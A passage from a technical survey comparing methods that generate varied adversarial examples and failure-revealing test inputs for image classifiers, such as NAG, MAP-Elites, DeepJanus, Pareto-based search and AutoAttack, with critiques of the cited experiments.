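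MAN gives one altered image for each combination of image and label. A generator can instead turn each random code, a short list of random numbers, into a different perturbation. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained such a generator on codes of ten numbers between −1 and 1. The generator does not take the image as input. Each perturbation is meant to work on almost any image, and it changes no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

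The loss adds a fooling term and a diversity term. If q is the probability that the classifier still gives to its original label, the fooling term is

−log(1 − q).

The loss is 2.3 when q, the original label's probability, is 0.9 and 0.1 when q is 0.1, so training lowers that probability without favouring any replacement label.

For the diversity term, training adds two perturbations from different codes, δ and δ′, to the same image and compares the classifier's outputs:

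−distance(f(x + δ), f(x + δ′)).

The minus sign means that a larger distance lowers the loss. The distance is 0 if both perturbations make the classifier certain of "otter", and 1 if one makes it certain of "otter" and the other makes it certain of "dome". The term rewards perturbations that lead to different labels, even if they look alike. Mopuri and colleagues also tried measuring the distance in earlier layers of the classifier. The resulting perturbations fooled about as many images but looked less varied.

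NAG changed the label that a network called VGG-F predicted for 94% of ImageNet validation images. To measure the spread, Mopuri and colleagues counted how many labels made up 95% of the predictions on the altered images. The count was 257 for NAG and 173 for an earlier method that computes one perturbation at a time. Both methods fooled the network on about 94% of the images, so the difference reflects a wider spread of wrong labels.

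A second experiment, on ResNet-50, is harder to interpret:

| Weight on the diversity term | Images fooled | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Mopuri and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between fooling the classifier and producing variety. But the count includes images that kept their original labels, which come from all 1,000 classes. A generator that fools the classifier on fewer images leaves more of those labels in place, which could raise the count without adding new errors.

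Both counts also pool 50,000 photographs. A single perturbation could produce hundreds of labels across so many images, so the counts do not measure how many wrong labels NAG can find for one seed input. The direct evidence is a single example in which the classifier gave the same photograph four different wrong labels under perturbations from four random codes. A tester could measure this by running a few hundred codes on each seed input and computing the diversity of failures.

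With MAN, a tester requests each label, and so knows which labels were tried and which attempts failed, but gets only one example per label. A tester using NAG samples random codes instead, which can produce many perturbations that lead to the same label, but may need many samples to find the rarer labels. If nine wrong labels were equally likely, it would take about 25 random codes on average to see them all. A label that appears for only 1% of codes would take 100 on average, and some labels may never appear.

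### Mode collapse

A generator that takes random codes may also produce nearly the same output for all of them. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, which *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) describes as a generative model concentrating on a small subset of plausible outcomes. NAG's fooling term would not prevent this, because a generator could minimise it by always returning the single most effective perturbation. Mopuri and colleagues note that earlier methods produced very similar perturbations even when rerun with different starting points or data orders.

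The diversity term discourages complete collapse, but it is weak against partial collapse. Suppose a generator can produce only k perturbations, all equally often, and each gives a different label with certainty. Two random codes then produce the same perturbation with probability 1/k, so the average distance is 1 − 1/k. Going from two perturbations to ten improves the term from 0.5 to 0.9, while going from ten to a hundred improves it only to 0.99.

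*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) identifies the same weakness in image generators. Losses that reward overall variety can still let many neighbouring codes produce indistinguishable outputs if the outputs vary enough elsewhere. A tester should therefore count distinct results rather than codes.

The kind of variety also depends on what the loss compares. In *PAPT++* (2026), an image generator without a diversity loss mostly produced eyeglasses seen from the front, with similar frames. Adding a loss that compares images using a separate network's description of their content made the viewpoints, frames and lens colours more varied. Such a loss would not necessarily produce a wider range of wrong labels, because a classifier could make the same mistake on all the different-looking glasses.

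### Changing shape, position and texture

The generators above mostly make faint changes to pixels. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) wanted to change what an image shows, such as the weather or an animal's pose. They used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to draw realistic images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. BigGAN generates each image from a random code and a class, so the image's intended label is known.

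BigGAN had no training in fooling classifiers, so each test still required a search:

1. Generate an image of one class, such as a palace, that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Adjust the outputs of the generator's first six layers, which mostly control large features such as shape and position.
3. Follow the gradient until the classifier confidently gives a chosen wrong label, such as "castle".

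This took 0.8 minutes per test on average. The pixel changes far exceeded the usual budgets, since moving a dog across a lawn alters thousands of pixels without changing what the picture shows.

To check whether the method finds real faults, Dunn and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on irrelevant features. One learned to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one. They generated 100 tests in each direction and judged by eye in how many the planted feature changed. The table gives four of the eight cases.

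| Classes | Planted feature | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alp and volcano | colour saturation | 94% | 88% |
| Palace and castle | clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Orange and lemon | leaves present or absent | 69% | 11% |
| Coffee mug and cup | side of the handle | 15% | 16% |

Even a low percentage can help a tester, because a few images of palaces under cloudy skies are enough to suggest why the classifier fails. Faint pixel changes could not reveal this cause, since they cannot turn a clear sky cloudy. But the search depends heavily on the generator, as the orange and lemon case shows. Dunn and colleagues suspect that BigGAN rarely generates lemons among leaves, in which case the search could seldom make the change that would have exposed the fault. GANs often fail to reproduce parts of their training data.

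They also tested whether classifiers adversarially trained against pixel changes still make these errors. They made tests to fool an ordinary network, EfficientNet-B4, and gave them to two adversarially trained networks, which correctly labelled 56% and 53% of the pixel-based tests but only 27% and 24% of the BigGAN tests. The gap was smaller when they made the tests to fool an ordinary ResNet-50. The two networks then correctly labelled 36% and 32% of the pixel-based tests, and 25% and 22% of the BigGAN tests.

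Dunn and colleagues conclude that the two methods find different faults. However, in their earlier experiments, people judged that only about 80% of the altered images still showed the original class. If 20% of the images here are also invalid and were all counted as errors, EfficientNet-B4's accuracy on the valid BigGAN tests rises from 27% and 24% to about 34% and 30%, which is still far from its accuracy on the pixel-based tests. ResNet-50's accuracy rises to 31% and 28%, within about five points of the pixel-based tests, so its results offer little support for the conclusion.

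### Searching the codes of an autoencoder

In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) used a different generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, partly to avoid mode collapse. Like the network in LATTE, it turns images into short codes and back, but it also receives the class as a separate input. The code therefore mainly records features that any class can have, such as brightness and size. The set of possible codes is called the latent space.

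For the German traffic signs in the GTSRB dataset, the code has 16 numbers. Speth and colleagues draw each number at random between −1 and 1, then use projected gradient descent to move it by up to 0.5 in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The decoder turns the result into an image of the chosen sign. This takes about 5 milliseconds per test.

The table compares the share of generated images that each classifier got wrong with the share for random codes.

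| Classifier | Random codes | After the search | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.21% | 14.7% | 70 times |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.9% | 75 times |
| GTSRB, convolutional network | 7.8% | 75.9% | 10 times |
| GTSRB, spatial transformer | 1.7% | 44.2% | 25 times |

The 75-fold increase is so large because random codes almost never fooled that classifier. Even after the search, more than three quarters of the images did not fool it. The search can also go farther from the centre of the latent space than the random codes did, to 1.5 instead of 1. On the first GTSRB network, random codes drawn from this wider range had a failure rate of 18%. Compared with that rate, the increase would be about 4-fold instead of 10-fold.

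The gradient-based search has a much larger advantage over random codes when both cover the same range. When the search started from the exact centre and moved each number in the code by up to 0.5, 65% of the images caused errors, compared with 2% for random codes.

To find out how many kinds of error these percentages included, Speth and colleagues grouped the failing codes with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that Aghababaeyan and colleagues used on misclassified images. Speth and colleagues then planted a fault by mislabeling training images with bright edges, about 10% of the total. For the "no passing" sign, one cluster of 385 failures was 0.41 from the average code of such bright-edged images, while all the clusters from the original classifier were more than 1.09 away. Because the cause was known in advance, this is better evidence than image similarity alone that a cluster can point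 to a specific fault.

The method can find only faults that involve features the autoencoder has learned. On CIFAR-100, it produced only blurred pictures, so Speth and colleagues could not test a classifier.

### Whether the true label survives

Generators that change shape or texture have no pixel budget to keep the image in its original class. ATNs have no budget either, and their training only penalises larger changes. Baluja and Fischer applied their ten ATNs one after another, each to the output of the last. All ten succeeded on 741 of the 1,000 digits, compared with 283 when each ATN started from the original. The chain succeeded more often because it erased the evidence for the true label, and by the ninth step most of the digits were unrecognisable.

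Speth and colleagues treat the class they gave the decoder as each image's true label. This is reasonable near the centre of the latent space, but they acknowledge that codes far from it can produce unrealistic images. Random codes with values between −2 and 2 caused errors 33% of the time without any search, but some of those images may not have shown a readable sign.

The goal of the search can make this worse. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) search a GAN's codes and require that a person still be able to classify the resulting images correctly. Yet one of their two scoring rules rewards an image for lowering the classifier's highest probability. An image that resembles no digit could score very well, even though the classifier makes no mistake by being unsure about it.

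A set of different errors can easily include some that come from invalid images. Suppose a tester has one image for each of nine wrong labels, and each image has an 80% chance of keeping its true label, as in the experiments by Dunn and colleagues. If the chances are independent, all nine images are valid only 13% of the time. With three images per label, every label has at least one valid image 93% of the time. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because the search for a given label may repeatedly turn the object into a real member of that class. People therefore need to check examples of every label, not just a random sample of the whole set.

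## Evolutionary search for separate kinds of failure

Most of the attacks described so far follow gradients or use a generator that someone trained with them. An evolutionary search needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a model whose internals the tester cannot see. It has five steps:

1. Start with a population of candidates, such as 100 randomly altered copies of one image.
2. Run the classifier on each candidate and compute its fitness, a number that measures how well it meets the tester's goal.
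3. Select the fittest candidates and discard the others.
4. Create new candidates from the survivors by mutation, which changes one candidate at random, or by crossover, which combines parts of two.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search reaches its goal or runs out of time.

If the fitness is the highest score of any wrong label, the population soon converges on one error. In classifier B from the earlier example, the correct class scores 0 at the point (x₁, x₂), and the three wrong classes score x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1.1 and −x₁ − 1.2. Suppose the first mutations of the seed input (0, 0) are (0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0). Their fitness values are −0.7, −0.8 and −0.9. If only the fittest survives, every later candidate descends from the one closest to class 1. The search discards the candidates closest to classes 2 and 3 in the first round, even though the errors in those classes are only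 10% and 20% farther from the seed than the error in class 1.

A larger population delays this outcome. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, list other remedies, such as raising the mutation rate when progress stalls or selecting partly for variety. But they write that searches using these methods still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions.

### Novelty search

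Novelty search ignores fitness and selects candidates that behave differently from those already found. The tester chooses a way to describe a candidate's behaviour, b(x), and a way to measure the distance between two behaviours. In the usual version, the novelty of a candidate is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(b(x), b_1) + … + dist(b(x), b_k)].

Here b_1 to b_k are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. Without the archive, the search could return to behaviours it had already explored.

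Suppose the seed input is a 7 and the behaviour is the classifier's list of probabilities for 7, 1 and 9. The archive holds two errors, with probabilities (10%, 90%, 0%) and (10%, 80%, 10%). The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, and k is 2. A candidate with (0%, 90%, 10%) is 10 points from both archived errors, so its novelty is 10. Another candidate, with (50%, 10%, 40%), is 80 points from one and 70 from the other, so its novelty is 75 and it ranks higher in the search.

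The classifier still labels the second candidate correctly, as a 7. Novelty search can use it as a stepping stone towards a 9, but the tester has to filter out such candidates at the end. According to *AI-GAs* (2019), Lehman and Stanley, who developed novelty search, showed that it can solve some problems on which a search for the objective gets stuck. In these problems, the route to a good solution passes through worse ones, which an ordinary evolutionary search would discard.

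The choice of behaviour determines what kind of variety the search finds. *AI-GAs* criticises most earlier methods for encouraging variety in what the search changes, such as the weights of a network that controls a robot, because many different weights make the robot do the same thing. The equivalent mistake in testing a classifier would be to measure variety by the distance between pixels when the aim is to find different wrong labels.

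Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives an example of this difference. A tool called Enki added simulated raindrops to CIFAR-10 images and searched for raindrops with varied effects on a network. It started with random raindrops and, after 30 generations, had converged on larger drops near the centre of the image, which produced the widest range of results. The effects had become more varied even though the drops were now more alike in size and position. A search for raindrops that looked different would have spread them across the image, including places where they had no effect.

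Enki's results do not show how many different wrong labels the raindrops caused. Two raindrops that reduce accuracy to 60% and 40% have different effects, but the classifier could be labeling every misclassified image "frog" in both cases.

Mouret and Clune point out that novelty search also struggles when there are too many possible behaviours. A classifier's 1,000 ImageNet probabilities can vary in endless ways that leave the label unchanged, so a search could keep finding new behaviours without finding new errors.

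### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for both variety and good performance. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) describes the goal as finding the best solution in each niche. In MAP-Elites, the best-known method, the niches are the cells of a grid. For example, a designer might divide robots by height and weight and look for the fastest robot in each cell. The algorithm works as follows:

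1. Generate some random candidates, and put each in the cell that matches its features.
2. If several candidates belong in the same cell, keep only the best, called the elite.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate its elite.
4. Find the cell where the new candidate belongs. Store it there if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the current elite. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

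A tester can find different errors by using one cell per wrong class. The table shows a short run on classifier B with a perturbation budget of 1.25. Each candidate belongs in the cell of its highest-scoring wrong class, and that class's score is the candidate's performance. The correct class always scores 0, so a positive score means an error.

| Step | Parent's cell | New candidate | Its cell | Score | Result |
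|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | −0.7 | stored |
| Start | – | (0.2, 0.6) | 2 | −0.5 | stored |
| 1 | 1 | (1.1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | replaces the elite |
| 2 | 2 | (−0.5, 0.3) | 3 | −0.7 | stored |
| 3 | 2 | (0.1, 1.2) | 2 | 0.1 | replaces the elite |
| 4 | 2 | (0.4, 0.8) | 2 | −0.3 | discarded |
| 5 | 3 | (−1.24, 0) | 3 | 0.04 | replaces the elite |

After five steps, the grid holds an error for each wrong label. The candidate from step 2 was not an error, and its score was much lower than the 0.1 already in cell 1. A search for the highest score would have discarded it. MAP-Elites kept it because cell 3 was empty, and its offspring became the third error.

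Its parent came from cell 2, which illustrates what Mouret and Clune call goal switching. A candidate that is good for one cell may be a useful starting point for another, so a shared search can do better than a separate search for each cell. They cite a 2015 experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues found better solutions in each cell with MAP-Elites than with separate searches.

This may be partly because good solutions resemble each other. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* argues that the elites of different cells are likely to lie in a small part of the search space. This is plausible for adversarial examples, since an attack on an image of a 7 has to weaken the evidence for a 7 whichever wrong label it targets, and a change that does so could help in several cells.

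Cells may also stay empty. In classifier A, no change within the budget of 1.25 makes class 2 or class 3 the highest-scoring wrong class, so those two cells would never fill. But an empty cell does not prove that a label is out of reach. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may be empty because no suitable candidate exists or because the search failed to find one.

The other drawback is that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. Mouret and Clune also say that the algorithm is unnecessary when one can move directly from cell to cell. A white-box attacker can nearly do this by choosing a target class and following the gradient towards it. MAP-Elites is therefore more useful for black-box testing, or when the tester wants to sort errors by a property that has no gradient.

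A second dimension, such as perturbation size, can make the grid more informative. Nine wrong labels and five size ranges would give 45 cells, and the smallest range with an error for each label would give a rough upper bound on the distance to that label. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also applies quality-diversity search to prompts for language models, and *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) applies it to test suites for agents.

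### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) used MAP-Elites to search for images that a classifier labels with high confidence but that people find unrecognisable. Each class had its own cell, where an image's score was the classifier's confidence in that class. A new image could replace the elite in any cell where it scored higher.

The evolutionary search used two image encodings. The direct encoding stored every pixel separately, and its images looked like static. The indirect encoding used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes.

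On MNIST, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, its median was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had images with at least 99% confidence. The indirect encoding raised the ImageNet median to about 88% after 5,000 generations.

The search had particular trouble with dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues considered ImageNet's many similar breeds as a possible explanation. A pattern that resembles one breed of terrier may also resemble several others, which would divide the classifier's confidence among them.

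These fooling images show that MAP-Elites can find a different error for most classes, but they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. The search had no seed input, so there was no original label to preserve and no perturbation to measure. The classifier also had no "none of these" option, so it had to assign some label even to static, and the error was its high confidence in that label. A fooling image labelled "starfish" therefore does not show that a small change could make the classifier mistake a photograph of a whale for a starfish.

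To search around a seed input instead, a tester would start with altered copies of one photograph, reject any candidate outside the perturbation budget, and leave out the cell for the true label.

### Several perturbations for each label

MAP-Elites keeps one candidate per cell, so a grid of nine wrong labels gives at most nine adversarial examples for each seed input. Suppose the cell for 1 contains a 7 with a thickened stroke. If the search then finds a speckled 7 that the classifier also labels as 1, MAP-Elites keeps only the one with the higher score, even though a developer might need both to plan repairs.

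A black-box search can avoid this by keeping a set of adversarial examples for each failure category and looking for varied perturbations within each set. The number of sets shows the breadth of the classifier's failures, and the variety within a set shows the depth of one of them. A tester could build such a search in two stages:

1. Use novelty search or MAP-Elites to find as many wrong labels as possible, comparing candidates by the classifier's outputs.
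2. For each label found, run a second novelty search that accepts only candidates with that label, and compare them by their perturbations.

The two stages need different distances, because if the second stage also compared outputs, it would reward small differences in confidence between candidates with the same label. Suppose three changes to a four-pixel image, (0.3, 0, 0, 0), (0.28, 0.02, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2), all produce the same wrong label. The L2 distance between the first and second is about 0.03, and between the first and third about 0.41. If the search can keep only two, it should keep the third change and one of the others.

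This procedure uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it does not depend on the type of model. The tester still has to choose mutations and distance measures that suit the data.

### Pairs of inputs on either side of a boundary

Evolutionary search can also map where failures begin. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) developed DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it gets wrong. They call a set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. A good digit classifier should fail only when a digit becomes hard for people to read, so the images on its frontier should be more ambiguous than those on a poor classifier's frontier.

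DeepJanus converts each digit into smooth curves and mutates it by moving one of the points that define them. It then turns the curves back into an image. Each candidate is a pair of images, which begins as two copies of the same seed input with a mutation applied to one of them. The search has two objectives:

- Maximise (distance to the nearest pair in the archive) − k × (distance between the two images).
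- Minimise e₁ × e₂ if this product is positive. If it is not, the value is −1.

The value e is the classifier's confidence in the true label minus its highest confidence in any other label, so it is negative for an error. A pair of images with e values of 0.4 and 0.3 has a product of 0.12. If a mutation lowers the second value to 0.05, the product falls to 0.02. If a mutation lowers it to −0.1 instead, the images lie on opposite sides of the boundary and the pair gets the best possible value, −1. If both images are misclassified, with values of −0.4 and −0.3, the product is 0.12 again, which discourages the search from moving both images past the boundary.

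The first objective spreads the pairs out. In preliminary runs without the distance to the archive, the search got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier. The archive also helps keep the pairs apart. A new pair on the frontier enters it if it is far enough from all the others. Otherwise, it competes with its nearest neighbour, and the archive keeps the pair whose two images are more alike.

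Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of a digit classifier, with accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%. They showed people 90 misclassified images from the frontier of each version, with one person judging each image. People recognised the intended digit in 69 of the images from the better classifier and 82 from the worse one. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average confidence in these correct answers was 0.46 for the better classifier and 1.52 for the worse one.

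In another survey, two people compared pairs of images, one from each frontier, and judged which was easier to read. Both chose the worse classifier's image in 77 cases and the better classifier's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. The paper describes only 90 such comparisons, plus 10 attention checks with obvious answers, so the total of 100 may include the checks. Subtracting all ten from the 77 would still leave a result of 67 to 4.

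They also tested a simulated car that steers by camera. For the better-trained version, only 1 of the 142 frontier roads on which the car left its lane met American guidelines for how sharply a road may bend, compared with 56 of 229 for the worse version. This is more useful than a count of failures because it separates failures on plausible roads from those on roads that should not be built.

However, DeepJanus does not search for different wrong labels. Its archive compares images by their pixels, so two distant pairs may both show a 5 that the classifier reads as an 8. To find a frontier for each wrong label, a tester could keep a separate archive per label.

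The comparison with DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels directly, is also weaker than it seems. DeepJanus's misclassified images were farther on average from a standard 5 than DLFuzz's (10.6 versus 9.9 for the better classifier), and Riccio and Tonella conclude that DeepJanus explored the frontier more thoroughly. But this average measures distance from one reference image, not how much the images differ from one another. A hundred nearly identical digits would have a high average if they were all far from the reference.

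### Maps of visible features

DeepHyperion uses a grid like that of MAP-Elites but divides inputs by features that people can understand. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) presents an improved version, DeepHyperion-CS. For each combination of features, a cell holds the input that fails or comes closest to failing. The features can describe the input or the system's behaviour. The search favours parents that contributed more to exploring the grid in earlier rounds.

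Suppose a tester divides slant and stroke thickness into five levels each, making a map with 25 cells. If failures fill the cells for thick digits that slant to the left and appear nowhere else, the map clearly suggests adding more of those digits to the training data. A list of wrong labels would not show this pattern.

The map shows when the classifier fails but not which wrong label it gives. A classifier could fail in all 25 cells by reading every 7 as a 1, which is only one kind of failure. Adding the wrong label as a third dimension would record this, but the nine possible wrong labels would increase the number of cells from 25 to 225, and the search would need more computation.

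The main practical difficulty is choosing the features. DeepHyperion needs experts to define the features and work out how to measure them. It also needs an input model that the search can mutate. Zohdinasab therefore developed DeepTheia, which uses a neural network to extract features and a diffusion model to alter images. In a human study, images in the same cell formed coherent groups, which suggests that people can make some sense of the automatically extracted features. Another tool, DeepAtash, generates failures for a cell that the tester selects, for instance because the system has started to receive such inputs in use.

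A clear feature map does not always explain why a network fails. Zohdinasab compared feature maps with two other ways to explain a network's mistakes and collected 48 questionnaires from experts. In 28% of cases, the experts found none of the explanations useful.

### The limits of Pareto-based search

DeepJanus has two objectives, so it needs a rule for comparing candidates that do well on different ones. It uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm based on Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other dominates form the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs.

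Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that this rule is unsuitable for finding the full range of failures. Suppose a test of a self-parking car counts as a failure if the car passes within 1 metre of a pedestrian at more than 2 metres per second. A search that minimises distance and maximises speed will rank a pass at 0.3 metres and 2.8 metres per second above one at 0.8 metres and 2.5 metres per second, because the first dominates the second. But both are failures, and they may have different causes.

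The general argument concerns dimensions:

1. With m objectives, a definition of failure usually covers an m-dimensional region of possible scores. In the parking example, it is a two-dimensional area.
2. The Pareto front has at most m − 1 dimensions, so here it is at most a curve.
3. A curve cannot cover an area, so the front leaves out most of the failures.
4. If no objective or input variable is redundant, the same is true of the inputs that produce those scores.

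The fourth step is the weakest, because the optimal inputs can fill a whole region if many inputs tie for the best scores. But the argument does not depend on which algorithm is used, so approximating the front better would not solve the problem.

Sorokin and colleagues tested a self-parking system in a simulator. The search could vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment when the pedestrian started walking. They first ran 15,625 evenly spaced tests to estimate where all the failures were, and 558 of these tests failed under their broadest definition of failure. They then measured the average distance from each of these known failures to the nearest failure that a search had found, so a lower value means better coverage.

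For example, suppose the known failures are at 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line. A search that finds failures at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 8 + 9) / 4 = 4.25. A search that finds only two, at 1 and 9, scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, which is much better.

The table compares four searches of 2,000 tests each under the broadest definition of failure. OMOPSO is another Pareto-based algorithm, modelled on swarms. The diversified version of NSGA-II uses two ideas from DeepJanus, rewarding distance from earlier tests and regularly replacing the worst candidates with new ones.

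| Search | Failures found in one run | Average distance over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 89 | 0.073 |
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 |
| Diversified NSGA-II | 137 | 0.153 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 |

NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random search but covered the failure region far less well, because its failures were close together. It found its first failure sooner, after 1.5 iterations on average compared with 5 for random search.

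The results on a digit classifier were similar. Random search covered the failures better than the other three methods under all three definitions of failure. Across both systems, the diversified version of NSGA-II closed about half the gap between NSGA-II and random search, but never did better than random search. Under the strictest definition for the parking system, the difference between random search and either version of NSGA-II was not statistically significant.

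The experiments support the practical warning more directly than they support the argument about dimensions. That argument is about the final Pareto front, but Sorokin and colleagues counted every failure found during each search. The poor coverage therefore shows that the searches ran most of their tests in a small area, much like the population that gathered around class 1 in classifier B.

Conditions also favoured random search. The parking system had three variables, and the digit search must have had three as well, since a grid with ten values per variable gave 1,000 images. Between 18% and 27% of these images were failures, whereas random codes almost never caused an error in the MNIST tests by Speth and colleagues.

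Earlier comparisons conflict on whether random search produces more varied failures than evolutionary search. Sorokin and colleagues cite one on lane keeping, in which random search did better than NSGA-II, and one on pedestrian detection, in which a genetic algorithm did better. None of these results shows which method finds more distinct wrong labels. A search could cover the whole failure region of a 5 and find only images that the classifier labels as 8.

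The argument does not apply to MAP-Elites or DeepHyperion, because a candidate can only displace candidates in its own cell. But each cell holds just one candidate, so these methods separate failures only as finely as the grid does. If each cell is a wrong label, for instance, the grid keeps one way to produce that label and loses the milder or rarer ones.

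## Should testing seek variety, the worst case, or simply more errors?

In the self-parking experiment by Sorokin and colleagues, NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random search but covered the range of failures far less well. Which search did better depends on the tester's goal. Some researchers want errors that differ, because each new kind may point to a new fault. Others want the worst case, usually the smallest change that causes an error, and value variety only if it helps them find that case. A third group wants as many errors as possible and regards variety as a distraction.

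### Variety as the goal

The argument for variety comes from ordinary software testing, where one faulty line may cause a thousand crashes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that many of a neural network's failures may likewise share one cause. A test set that keeps exposing the same weakness wastes computing time and the time of the people who label the test images.

Suppose a classifier has ten faults. One causes 91% of its errors, and each of the other nine causes 1%. A tester who examines errors at random will, on average, find 6.7 of the faults in the first 100 errors and all ten after about 283. If the tester could choose errors that all had different causes, ten errors would be enough.

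In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between a test set's diversity and the share of its images that the classifier got wrong. They suspected that repeated errors had obscured the result. A simpler explanation is that more diverse test sets do not contain more errors, which would not matter to a tester looking for more kinds of error.

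Testers cannot see the causes of a classifier's errors in advance, so those who want varied errors have to select inputs using a measurable proxy for variety. The case for doing so depends on how well the proxy tracks differences in those causes.

### Variety as a route to the worst case

When a tester restarts projected gradient descent to look for the worst case, the usual starting points are copies of the image with random noise added. Tashiro, Song and Ermon, in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (2020), found that such copies look different as lists of pixels but produce nearly the same logits. Their alternative, Output Diversified Sampling, looks for changes that spread the logits apart:

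1. Draw a random number between −1 and 1 for each class. Call the list w.
2. Multiply each class's logit by its number and add up the results, which gives w · f(x).
3. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels, and scale it to length 1:

v = gradient of (w · f(x)) / ||gradient of (w · f(x))||.

4. Move the image in the direction v.

In the four-pixel example from the first section, suppose the logit for A is constant. If the random numbers for A, B and C are (−0.5, 0.9, −0.3), then v is (0, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). This v darkens the last three pixels, which raises the logit for B and leaves C's unchanged. If the numbers are (−0.2, 0.1, 0.9), then v is about (−1, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04). This v mostly darkens the first pixel, which mainly raises the logit for C.

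On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, two such steps produced starting points whose logits were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for random noise. Tashiro and colleagues then ran projected gradient descent from both kinds of starting point, with 20 restarts and the same total computation. Accuracy under attack was 44.45% with the new starting points and 46.06% with noise. The difference was smaller on ImageNet (42.3% against 43.5%) and close to zero on MNIST.

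After tuning, the attack reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.00% with 3,000 gradient steps per image. The MultiTargeted attack, which aims each restart at a different wrong class, had reached 44.03% with 180,000. The comparison does not show how well MultiTargeted would have done with 3,000 steps, but random directions could clearly replace a list of targets without much computation.

A black-box attacker has no access to the target model's gradients, so Tashiro and colleagues computed the direction on surrogate models, other networks trained for the same task. They combined this with SimBA, an attack that picks a direction, tries adding and subtracting it, and keeps a change that increases the loss. The table shows the results for 300 ImageNet photographs with four surrogates.

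| Attack | Goal | Average queries | Median L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | any wrong label | 909 | 2.95 |
| SimBA with diversified directions | any wrong label | 242 | 1.40 |
| SimBA | a chosen wrong label | 7,114 | 7.00 |
| SimBA with diversified directions | a chosen wrong label | 3,503 | 3.55 |

The method halved the number of queries SimBA needed to reach a chosen label and cut the number by almost three quarters for any wrong label. However, ordinary SimBA used no surrogates, so some of the gain may come from the extra networks rather than from variety. In a fairer comparison, the attack with diversified directions and a rival, P-RGF, used the same single surrogate. Under L2, the diversified attack needed an average of 1,043 queries to reach a chosen label, compared with 2,296 for P-RGF. For any wrong label, it needed 133, compared with 211. Variety therefore seems to help in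 its own right, provided the surrogate is a trained network, since surrogates with random weights did not produce varied outputs in the target.

The search here varies the directions it tries. Tashiro and colleagues measured success rates, the number of queries and the size of the change, but not how many different wrong labels the search produced. A tester could use the same starting points to collect different errors, but the experiments don't show how many labels that would reach.

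### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack gets its variety from combining attacks with different weaknesses. It runs them in this order:

1. The first is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true label's probability.
2. The second uses the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the true class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged but can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss too small to use.
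3. Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the minimal perturbation by treating the decision boundary as locally flat, much as DeepFool does.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence makes them useless.

AutoAttack's second and third attacks try several target classes, but AutoAttack stops at the first success, so it records at most one wrong label per image.

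The query counts that Scionis and colleagues report fit this early stopping. Under L2, AutoAttack used an average of 195 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 model with no robust accuracy, and 7,566 on one with 77.1% robust accuracy. It uses most of its queries on images that never fail. That makes sense for measuring robust accuracy, but the tester learns least about the images that fail most easily, which may have many other errors nearby.

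### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

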